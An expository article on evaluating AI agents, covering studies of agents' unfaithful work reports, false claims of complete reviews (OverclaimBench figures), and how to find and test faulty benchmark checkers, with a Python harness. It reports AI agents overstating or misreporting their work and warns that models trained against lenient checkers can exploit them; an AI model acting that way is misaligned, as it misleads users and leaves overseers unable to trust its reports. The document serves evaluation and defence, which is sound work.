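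The judges were also old models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. Yang, He and colleagues got better results from GPT-6 Astra in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026). When simply asked to find unfaithful claims in a report, the model found 59.7% of them, and 78.8% of its flags were correct. When asked to list the report's claims and compare each with the records of the work, it found 87.0%, and 90.9% of its flags were correct. Both methods used the same model and records, so the improvement came from the procedure. Yang and colleagues caution that their reference labels may share errors with the detector.

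### Claims to have read everything

Some work doesn't change the final state. If a user asks for a review of 100 files, the files are the same afterwards whether the agent read all of them or none. The evaluator can instead compare the report with a log of the agent's tool calls and what they returned.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) did this with OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks covering program code, mathematical proofs and a software team's backlog. All the files for a task fit in each model's context window. A file counted as touched if a tool returned at least one line that appears in no other file, so opening a file briefly was enough. Twelve models ran each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

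| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Incomplete, claimed to be complete | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, gap admitted | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |

A program measured which files the agent had touched. A language model then read the final report together with that measurement and decided what the report claimed. This is better than asking the model whether the work was done, because it only has to classify a text.

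Smyth and colleagues' main figure is that 80.4% of incomplete reviews were misleading, meaning that the agent either made a false claim or didn't mention the gap. Omitting the gap isn't a false statement, but it was still a failure because the prompts had asked the agents to explain the scope of their review. Counting omissions changes the ranking. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims, at 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, compared with 59.0% for Claude Opus 5. But Grok didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%, while Opus always either claimed completeness or admitted the gap. With both kinds of failure counted, Opus had the lowest rate of the twelve, at 59.0%, and Grok's was 75.6%.

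The false claims hid missed defects from users. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that reported an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew about the gap.

A separate experiment with six of the models tested whether delegating work to other agents would help. Delegation was compulsory in 600 runs and forbidden in another 600. Compulsory delegation cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46.0% to 30.5% of all runs, so fewer users would have been misled.

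These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior.

### Reports on real coding and research work

Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from recordings of developers' ordinary sessions with coding agents and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.2%). This rate can't be compared directly with the rates for false success, because it covers reports on successful work as well as failures, and a claim counts as unfaithful if the records contradict it or it goes beyond what they establish.

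They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what the work achieved, often after doing much of it properly. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but the user's request concerned a different branch. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy when the health check had tested the previous version. An evaluator who confirmed only that a push had happened, or that the service was healthy, would have passed both. The evaluator has to check the exact branch or version that the task named.

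Some of the errors were miscounts, like the wrong totals that models report for their own plans. An agent that had added four items to a list of six reported a total of 14, but a listing of the folder showed ten.

A finished paper doesn't show that the research succeeded. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes agents that had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original papers' authors rejected both results. If a write-up claims that a new method beats an old one, the evaluator should run both and measure the difference.

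Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the work. They suggest testing the scoring with three reports on the same work, one accurate, one overstated and one too cautious. All three should get the same credit for the task, and only the accurate one should get full credit for reporting. The cautious report is needed because scoring that only penalized false claims could give full credit to an agent that reported almost nothing.

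### Why agents report success they have not achieved

One explanation is that the agent misjudges the state, as clearly happens in some cases. In one of Yin and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged confirmation from the altered website and finished without checking the order. Agents are also overconfident when they only have to estimate their chances. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Even agents that check their work may use the wrong test. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that many late failures occurred because the agent accepted as proof a final check against criteria it had invented.

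In robot tasks, agents usually had enough information to detect the failures they reported as successes, so missing information was not the main cause of the false reports. Bai and colleagues gave a fresh judge only the last camera images the agent had already received. The judge detected the failure in 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge used the same underlying model as the agent. Codex had made 92.1% of these claims without looking at the scene again, so the model could often have detected the failure but didn't check.

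Another possibility is that agents end with a report of success out of habit. The two AppWorld designs that always write "success", whatever the outcome, are an extreme case. OverclaimBench also fits this explanation, because runs that read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as runs that read nearly all of it. If agents were misjudging how much they had read, they should make that mistake less often when they had read very little.

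The habit may come from training that rewards apparent success. If the grader sees only the report, an agent can earn the same reward for claiming to have done the work as for doing it. Smyth and colleagues point out that OpenAI blamed this kind of grading for false claims its o3 model made about its own actions. OpenAI then trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, but 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. The explanation could still be right, because training on impossible tasks may not carry over to tasks that are merely tedious.

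None of these studies varied the training, so they can't show whether the habit comes from rewards or from something else, such as imitation of human reports. A direct test would train copies of one model, some with a grader that reads only the report and others with a grader that checks the state, and compare their claims on the same tasks.

If agents falsely claim completion mostly because they misjudge the state, making them look again before they finish should help. Bai and colleagues tried something similar by telling agents whether each grasp or placement had worked. With this feedback, 13 of 16 failures (81.2%) ended in a completion claim, compared with 14 of 16 (87.5%) without it, a difference of one attempt.

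### When the state does not record a requirement

A database often shows what happened but not how. In the refund example, the shop's policy might require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before paying, but the final rows would be the same whether or not it did. Zhang, Bai and colleagues check such requirements against the record of messages and actions, and declare a requirement unchecked if no available evidence could show whether the agent met it.

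| Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| One refund of $45 to the right card | Database after the run |
| No other changes | Database before and after |
| Customer confirmed before the refund | Order of messages and tool calls |
| Agent told the customer the correct amount | Closing message, compared with the database |
| Customer understood the return conditions | None, so unchecked |

The log should come from the software that carries out the tool calls, not from the agent. An agent's statement that "I have checked the policy" is another self-report, while a server's record of the request for the policy page is evidence that the page was opened. That record doesn't establish how much the agent read. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs where the agent touched every file, it read less than half of the lines.

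Logs are also necessary when an action leaves no trace in the final state or the agent later reverses it. If an agent cancels an order and then restores it, the database may look untouched even though the customer has received a cancellation email. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot control, grades 21 of its 25 tasks by the final physical state and the other four by whether a required event happened during the run. The agent ends an attempt by calling a function named "done", which the benchmark records as a claim and compares with the result of a hidden checker.

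An unchecked requirement should not count as met. The evaluator can report that a run passed every checked requirement and list the unchecked ones. If an important requirement is unchecked, it is usually best to change the environment so that it records the missing fact. For example, the shop's software could store the customer's confirmation with the refund, so that the next comparison of the database would also check for the confirmation.

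## When the checker is wrong, and how to test it

One wrong symbol in a checker can make it reject the best answer. Suppose the capacity check in the evaluator for the small facility location problem used "less than" instead of "at most". Answer C fills f3 to capacity, so the checker would reject C, the only optimal plan. Answer A would still pass, and its cost of 320 would make it look like the best of the three.

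The cheapest plan that passes the faulty check costs 310. It serves c1 from f1, and c2 and c3 from f3. No model could then get within 3.3% of the reference value of 300, so a reader might conclude that models can find feasible plans but never optimal ones.

Failing a correct answer like C is a false reject. Passing a wrong answer is a false accept.

### Wrong answers that pass

The simplest cause of a false accept is a constraint that the evaluator forgot to check, such as the ban on opening f2 and f3 together. In agent tasks, the forgotten constraint may be that nothing else should change. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, took correct runs, planted one error in each and submitted them to the official checkers. WorkArena is a set of browser tasks in ServiceNow, a business software platform.

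In one AppWorld task, the agent must request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. The checker matches requests to coworkers by recipient, so it can't distinguish two requests to the same person from one. When Abrich repeated the last action of each run, the checkers passed a confirmed duplicate on six of 48 tasks. In WorkArena, all 36 runs in which an extra form field was filled in passed when the checker ran once, after submission. Planted omissions and wrong values never produced a confirmed false accept. Abrich designed the errors after reading the checkers' code, so the counts don't show how common such gaps are.

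A checker may also inspect only the form of an answer. Zhang and colleagues, who built *Veritas*, found examples in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. One checker for a data-transfer task compares five totals but doesn't check which customer each transaction belongs to, so it gives full marks even if every transaction goes to "unknown customer". Another searches an analysis script for five text patterns, which a single line of unused code can match. This second checker passed a solution whose patient survival times were random numbers.

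Pass marks can also let errors through. Liu and colleagues had set some of ReviveBench's pass marks at 90% of the test cases. With 13 circuit designs, 12 correct ones were enough for full marks, even though a solver had proved the thirteenth wrong. A percentage makes sense for numerical agreement, but not when each failure is proof of an error. The fluid simulation without a grid was the benchmark's other known false accept.

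### Correct answers that fail

Many false rejects come from a convention that the checker assumes but the prompt doesn't state. In one ReviveBench task, the reference results for foreign currency included a scale factor that the specification didn't define. Anyone who followed the specification got different figures and failed.

Sometimes the prompt and the checker contradict each other. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as text. The evaluation script searches for drug names such as "Foscarnet", so it rejects a list in the requested format. The task had passed several rounds of human review.

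A checker may also reject a valid alternative because its author had one solution in mind. If the facility location checker compared each plan with the stored optimal plan, it would reject the feasible plan that opens f1 and f2. A threshold can also be too strict. Liu and colleagues found four tolerances that the methods prescribed in the same specifications could not meet.

### Errors the checker shares with the reference

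Testing the checker on the reference solution would expose the "less than" mistake, unless the solver that produced the reference made the same mistake. If the solver also required every load to stay below capacity, the reference value would be 310, the reference plan would pass, and a model that found that plan would get a gap of zero. C would still fail, even though all the numbers would be consistent.

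In *ConstraintBench*, the checker is a separate program from the solver's model, but it recalculates the objective with the same mathematical formulation. Using separate programs protects against coding errors in either one, but not against a mistake in the formulation.

Liu and colleagues had this problem in a task about software for industrial controllers, which run their logic in repeated cycles called scans. Their reference program delayed a signal by one scan, contradicting the worked example in their specification. The expected answers came from the same program, so comparing the two showed perfect agreement. The team discovered the error only when three models produced identical logs that were one scan earlier than the reference.

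The remedy is to test the checker against an expected result that does not come from the shared formulation. Liu and colleagues recommend working one out by hand and storing it with the task. For a small optimization problem, a second person can write a brute-force search from the prompt alone. The facility location problem has 8 possible sets of open facilities and 27 assignments, so the search covers only 216 combinations.

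Scores can also be wrong if the checker and the solver apply different rules, as may have happened in *ConstraintBench* with the rule of one facility per customer. Suppose c1's demand in the small problem were 25 units instead of 30. A solver that can split a customer's demand between facilities would fill f3 with 70 units and send the other 15 to f1, for a cost of 290. If the checker requires one facility per customer, the best plan it accepts costs 295, so every model would have a gap of at least 1.7%, even with a perfect plan.

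### Why one audit found strict checkers and another found lenient ones

Liu and colleagues recorded 28 checker defects while building and auditing ReviveBench. They had first blamed the model for all but one of them.

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported an audit of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. A language model agent read about 43,000 lines of checker code and flagged 723 suspected faults. A second agent tried to refute them, and 158 remained. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of these and confirmed 36 faults across 27 tasks. Each of the 27 checkers accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. Another 31 tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' setup, so the true number of faults may be higher.

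| Audit | Too strict | Too lenient | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReviveBench, 28 defects | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| Agents' Last Exam, 158 surviving findings | 29 | 91 | 38 |

Half of the "other" findings for Agents' Last Exam were omitted checks, which also make a checker lenient.

Neither paper compares its results with the other's, but much of the difference probably comes from how each team searched. Liu and colleagues mostly investigated cases where a model's work failed and the reference disagreed. This can reveal false rejects, but a false accept shows up as a pass, which nobody has a reason to investigate. Zhang and colleagues looked for gaps in the code and built near-misses, answers that fall just short of correct, which is a good way to find lenient checks.

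The history of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI, which had hired the developers, drew a verified set of 500 from the remaining tasks. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

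Neither audit therefore shows which kind of fault is more common in general, and an evaluator has to search for both.

The two kinds also do different damage. A false reject lowers a model's score, but a false accept can make extra attempts useless. Suppose a system generates answers until the checker accepts one. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, and the checker passes all correct answers and a share $a$ of wrong ones, the probability that the accepted answer is correct is

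$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,a}.$$

With $p$ and $a$ both at 10%, this is 53%. On a harder task, where only 1% of answers are correct, it is 9%, and more attempts do not raise it. Training has a similar problem. Abrich identified three training methods that use AppWorld's tests as the reward, and all three would give the duplicate payment request the full reward.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Possible fault | What to examine first |
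|---|---|---|
| Many models fail with the same message | Unstated convention | The size of each violation |
| Separate answers agree with each other but not with the reference | Wrong reference or undefined quantity | How each side defines the quantity |
| More reasoning never changes the score | A check that correct work can't pass | The checks that always fail |
| Many plans are feasible but none is optimal | Unattainable reference value | Whether the reference solution passes |
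| An empty answer passes | Missing or form-only check | The requirement for an actual solution |

Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 at five levels of reasoning effort on a task to build drawing software. It scored 29 out of 31 at every level. Faults in the checker had caused both lost points, and once they were fixed, all five runs scored 31. By contrast, three versions of GPT-5.6 failed a circuit simulation task on different circuits, with only two failures common to all three. When failures vary like this, the models' own programs are more likely to be the cause, though the checker could still be wrong.

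Agreement among models is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove they are right. In one ReviveBench case, four submissions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was correct. Before measuring the area, the program that created the task had repaired a polygon whose edges crossed, but the grading program had not, so the two used different definitions of area. Models may also share a mistake, especially if they learned from similar data.

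### Two suspicious patterns in ConstraintBench

In *ConstraintBench*, "duration too short" errors make up most of the 1,412 violations in project planning. They occurred with all six models and on nearly every task. Tso and colleagues conclude that the models misunderstood how durations work, but the same pattern would appear if the models and the checker counted periods differently.

Suppose a task needs three periods and starts in period 1. It finishes in period 3 if "finish" means the last period of work, or at 4 if it means the point when the next task can begin. Here is a schedule that uses the first meaning, with the duration a checker would calculate under each.

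| Task | Periods needed | Start | Finish | Finish − start + 1 | Finish − start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dig | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Pour | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cure | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

A checker that subtracts the start from the finish would reject every line of this correct schedule as one period too short. With the reverse mismatch, the checker would instead measure each task as one period too long.

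We can't tell from the paper whether this happened, because it doesn't state the counting convention and the only prompt it prints is for facility location. Ten project plans were feasible, and three of those came within 0.1% of the reference. Models could therefore sometimes produce plans the checker accepted, but that doesn't show whether the prompt made the convention clear.

The stored answers could settle most of the question. If nearly every task is short by exactly one period, the cause is almost certainly the counting convention. If the shortfalls vary, the models probably misread the durations. A mismatch caused by the convention would still be the models' fault if the prompt had explained it.

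Bin packing raises a similar question. Tso and colleagues classify bin names such as "b2-1" as invented, but "b2-1" also looks like a name for the first bin of type b2. If the prompt listed types of bin and how many of each were available, a model would need some way to distinguish bins of the same type. If it listed every bin separately, the checker was right to reject the name. GPT-5.2-pro produced feasible packings on 70% of these tasks and o4-mini on 5%, so at least one model usually found names that the checker accepted. As a diagnostic, the evaluator could remove the suffixes, treat each original name as a separate bin of that type, and count how many packings would then be feasible.

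Each domain contributes a tenth of the tasks. If every failure in these two domains were a false reject, which is very unlikely, the benchmark's average feasibility would rise from 53.9% to 70.4%.

### How to test a checker

The evaluator should label each test answer with the correct verdict before running the checker, so that the checker's output can't influence the label. For *EngiWorld*, a benchmark of 1,301 engineering tasks, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) also had a second person review the labels without seeing the checker's output. The following tests cover the faults described above.

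1. Submit the reference solution. It should pass and receive the reference value.
2. Submit an empty answer, then one that reports good results but contains no solution. Both should fail.
3. Submit mutants, which are correct answers altered to break one constraint each. All should fail.
4. Delete each check in turn and run the tests again. At least one mutant should now pass, or the tests would not notice if that check stopped working.
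5. Submit valid solutions that differ from the reference. They should pass.
6. Solve the task exactly as the prompt prescribes. If it asks for hours to one decimal place, for example, round the reference solution the same way and confirm that it still passes.
7. Once models have answered, look for separate answers that agree with each other but not with the checker, and find out why.

For the facility location problem, these cases cover the first five tests.

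| Test answer | Correct verdict | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| C | Pass | "Less than" instead of "at most" |
| f1 and f2 open, c2 served by f2, the rest by f1 | Pass | Accepting only the reference plan |
| Nothing open, nobody served | Fail | No check that customers are served |
| Only "total cost 300" | Fail | Trusting the claimed value |
| C without c2 | Fail | Missing customers allowed |
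| C with c1 also assigned to f1 | Fail | Two facilities for one customer allowed |
| C with f1 left off the open list | Fail | Closed facilities may serve |
| C with f3's capacity cut to 69 | Fail | No capacity limit, or one that is too loose |
| B | Fail | Missing ban on f2 and f3 |

The answer that contains only a total should fail when the evaluator tries to extract decision variables from it. A short program can run the other cases and the deletion test.

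```python
def passes(checks, plan, data):
    return all(r["satisfied"] for check in checks
               for r in check(plan, data))

def test_checker(checks, cases):
    for name, plan, data, expected in cases:
        assert passes(checks, plan, data) == expected, name
    for removed in checks:
        rest = [c for c in checks if c is not removed]
        noticed = any(passes(rest, plan, data) != expected
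                      for _, plan, data, expected in cases)
        assert noticed, f"no case needs {removed.__name__}"
```

If nobody can build a mutant that exposes the deletion of a check, that check may be redundant. For example, a capacity check that gives closed facilities a capacity of zero already rejects any plan that uses one, so deleting the separate check for closed facilities changes nothing.

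Gao and colleagues ran several of these tests. All 96 reference solutions in a random sample passed after review and repair, as did 85 valid alternatives. The checkers rejected all 21 empty submissions and all 21 that stated metrics without supplying the design. These rejections are reassuring, but such submissions are the easiest to catch.

Near-misses are a harder test of a checker. Zhang and colleagues created them for 146 airline and banking tasks in tau2-bench by removing a step from the reference solution or slightly changing a value. On 33 tasks, the official checker rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught 53% of the near-misses on average. On another 23 tasks, an agent that did nothing earned full marks, because the correct solution made no change to the database and the checker tested only the database.

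A checker that accepts an altered solution isn't always faulty, because the alteration may be harmless. In two other benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues made 279 altered versions of reference solutions by cutting scripts short or corrupting output files. The official tests accepted 90, and 75 of those still met every requirement. Someone therefore has to examine each accepted version before anyone changes the checker.

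If the checker includes a language model or a time limit, the evaluator should also run it several times on the same answers. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, uses a language model as judge. Even with the judge's randomness setting at zero, its verdict on identical input changed for 72 of 500 tasks.

Language models can help find faults before anyone runs a test. Tu and colleagues gave a model each task's instructions, reference solution, evaluation script and software environment, and asked it to look for contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, this method found 12 defects that the benchmark's developers confirmed. On 50 biology tasks, five models together found 20 of the 24 problems that experts had identified, for less than $15. Some of the reported faults will be false alarms, so a person has to confirm them.

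### Rescoring after a repair

When a repair changes only the checker, such as replacing "less than" with "at most", the evaluator can rescore the stored answers. When a repair adds information to the prompt, such as a sentence about how to count periods, Liu and colleagues run the models again, because the old answers were responses to a different question.

Some faults can be fixed in either the instructions or the tests. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe two repaired versions of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Where instructions and tests disagreed, one version changed the instructions to state what the tests expected. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, because stating the expectation can reveal part of the answer. For an ambiguous schedule, the checker could accept a plan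 that is feasible throughout under one of the two ways of counting periods, and use that same convention to calculate the project's length. It should not choose the more favorable convention separately for each task.

The evaluator should rescore every model's answers, including those that passed. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and reran 19 agents. On one task, the average pass rate rose from 5% to 80%, because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. On another, it fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken setup had left the tests with nothing to compare answers against, so wrong answers had passed. Individual agents' scores shifted by up to 12 percentage points and their ranks by up to three places.

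Twelve of the 28 tasks had become faulty after release, when software packages or websites they depended on changed. A checker that passed every test last year can therefore be wrong today. Buchanan and colleagues recommend rerunning the reference solutions regularly and publishing each repaired benchmark as a numbered version with a list of changes. Maintainers should also add the answer that revealed a fault to the permanent test cases, so that a later edit can't bring the fault back unnoticed.

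A repaired checker needs its own test, because the repair can make it reject correct work. Abrich gave each of the two affected AppWorld checkers a rule that counts the new records. The repaired checkers rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed.

### Are faulty checkers any better than self-reports?

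An untested checker's verdict is arguably just another unverified claim, made by the evaluator instead of the model. Liu and colleagues' experience supports this, since they trusted their checkers over the models in 27 cases where the checkers were wrong.

An evaluator can test a checker on answers whose correct verdict is known, and the result still holds when the same program grades another model. If the evaluator finds a fault, they can fix it once and rerun the checker on the stored answers to correct every verdict the fault affected. By contrast, a model that reports 50 totals correctly may misreport the next one, and finding that error doesn't reveal which other totals are wrong.

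The share of verdicts that are wrong may be smaller than the share of tasks the audits found defective. Zhang and colleagues counted a task as defective if its checker misjudged at least one answer they had built themselves, and agents may rarely produce such answers. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired almost a third of Terminal-Bench, the new ranking of agents still correlated at 0.958 with the old one.

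A faulty checker can make a comparison unfair even when it scores every model. The Terminal-Bench repairs moved Claude Opus 4.6 up three places in the ranking when it ran in Claude Code, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. A fault does more harm if developers train a model against the checker, because the model can learn to exploit the fault.

The objection is therefore right about untested checkers. Evaluators should publish the test answers and their expected verdicts along with the scores, so that readers can run the tests and add cases the evaluators missed.
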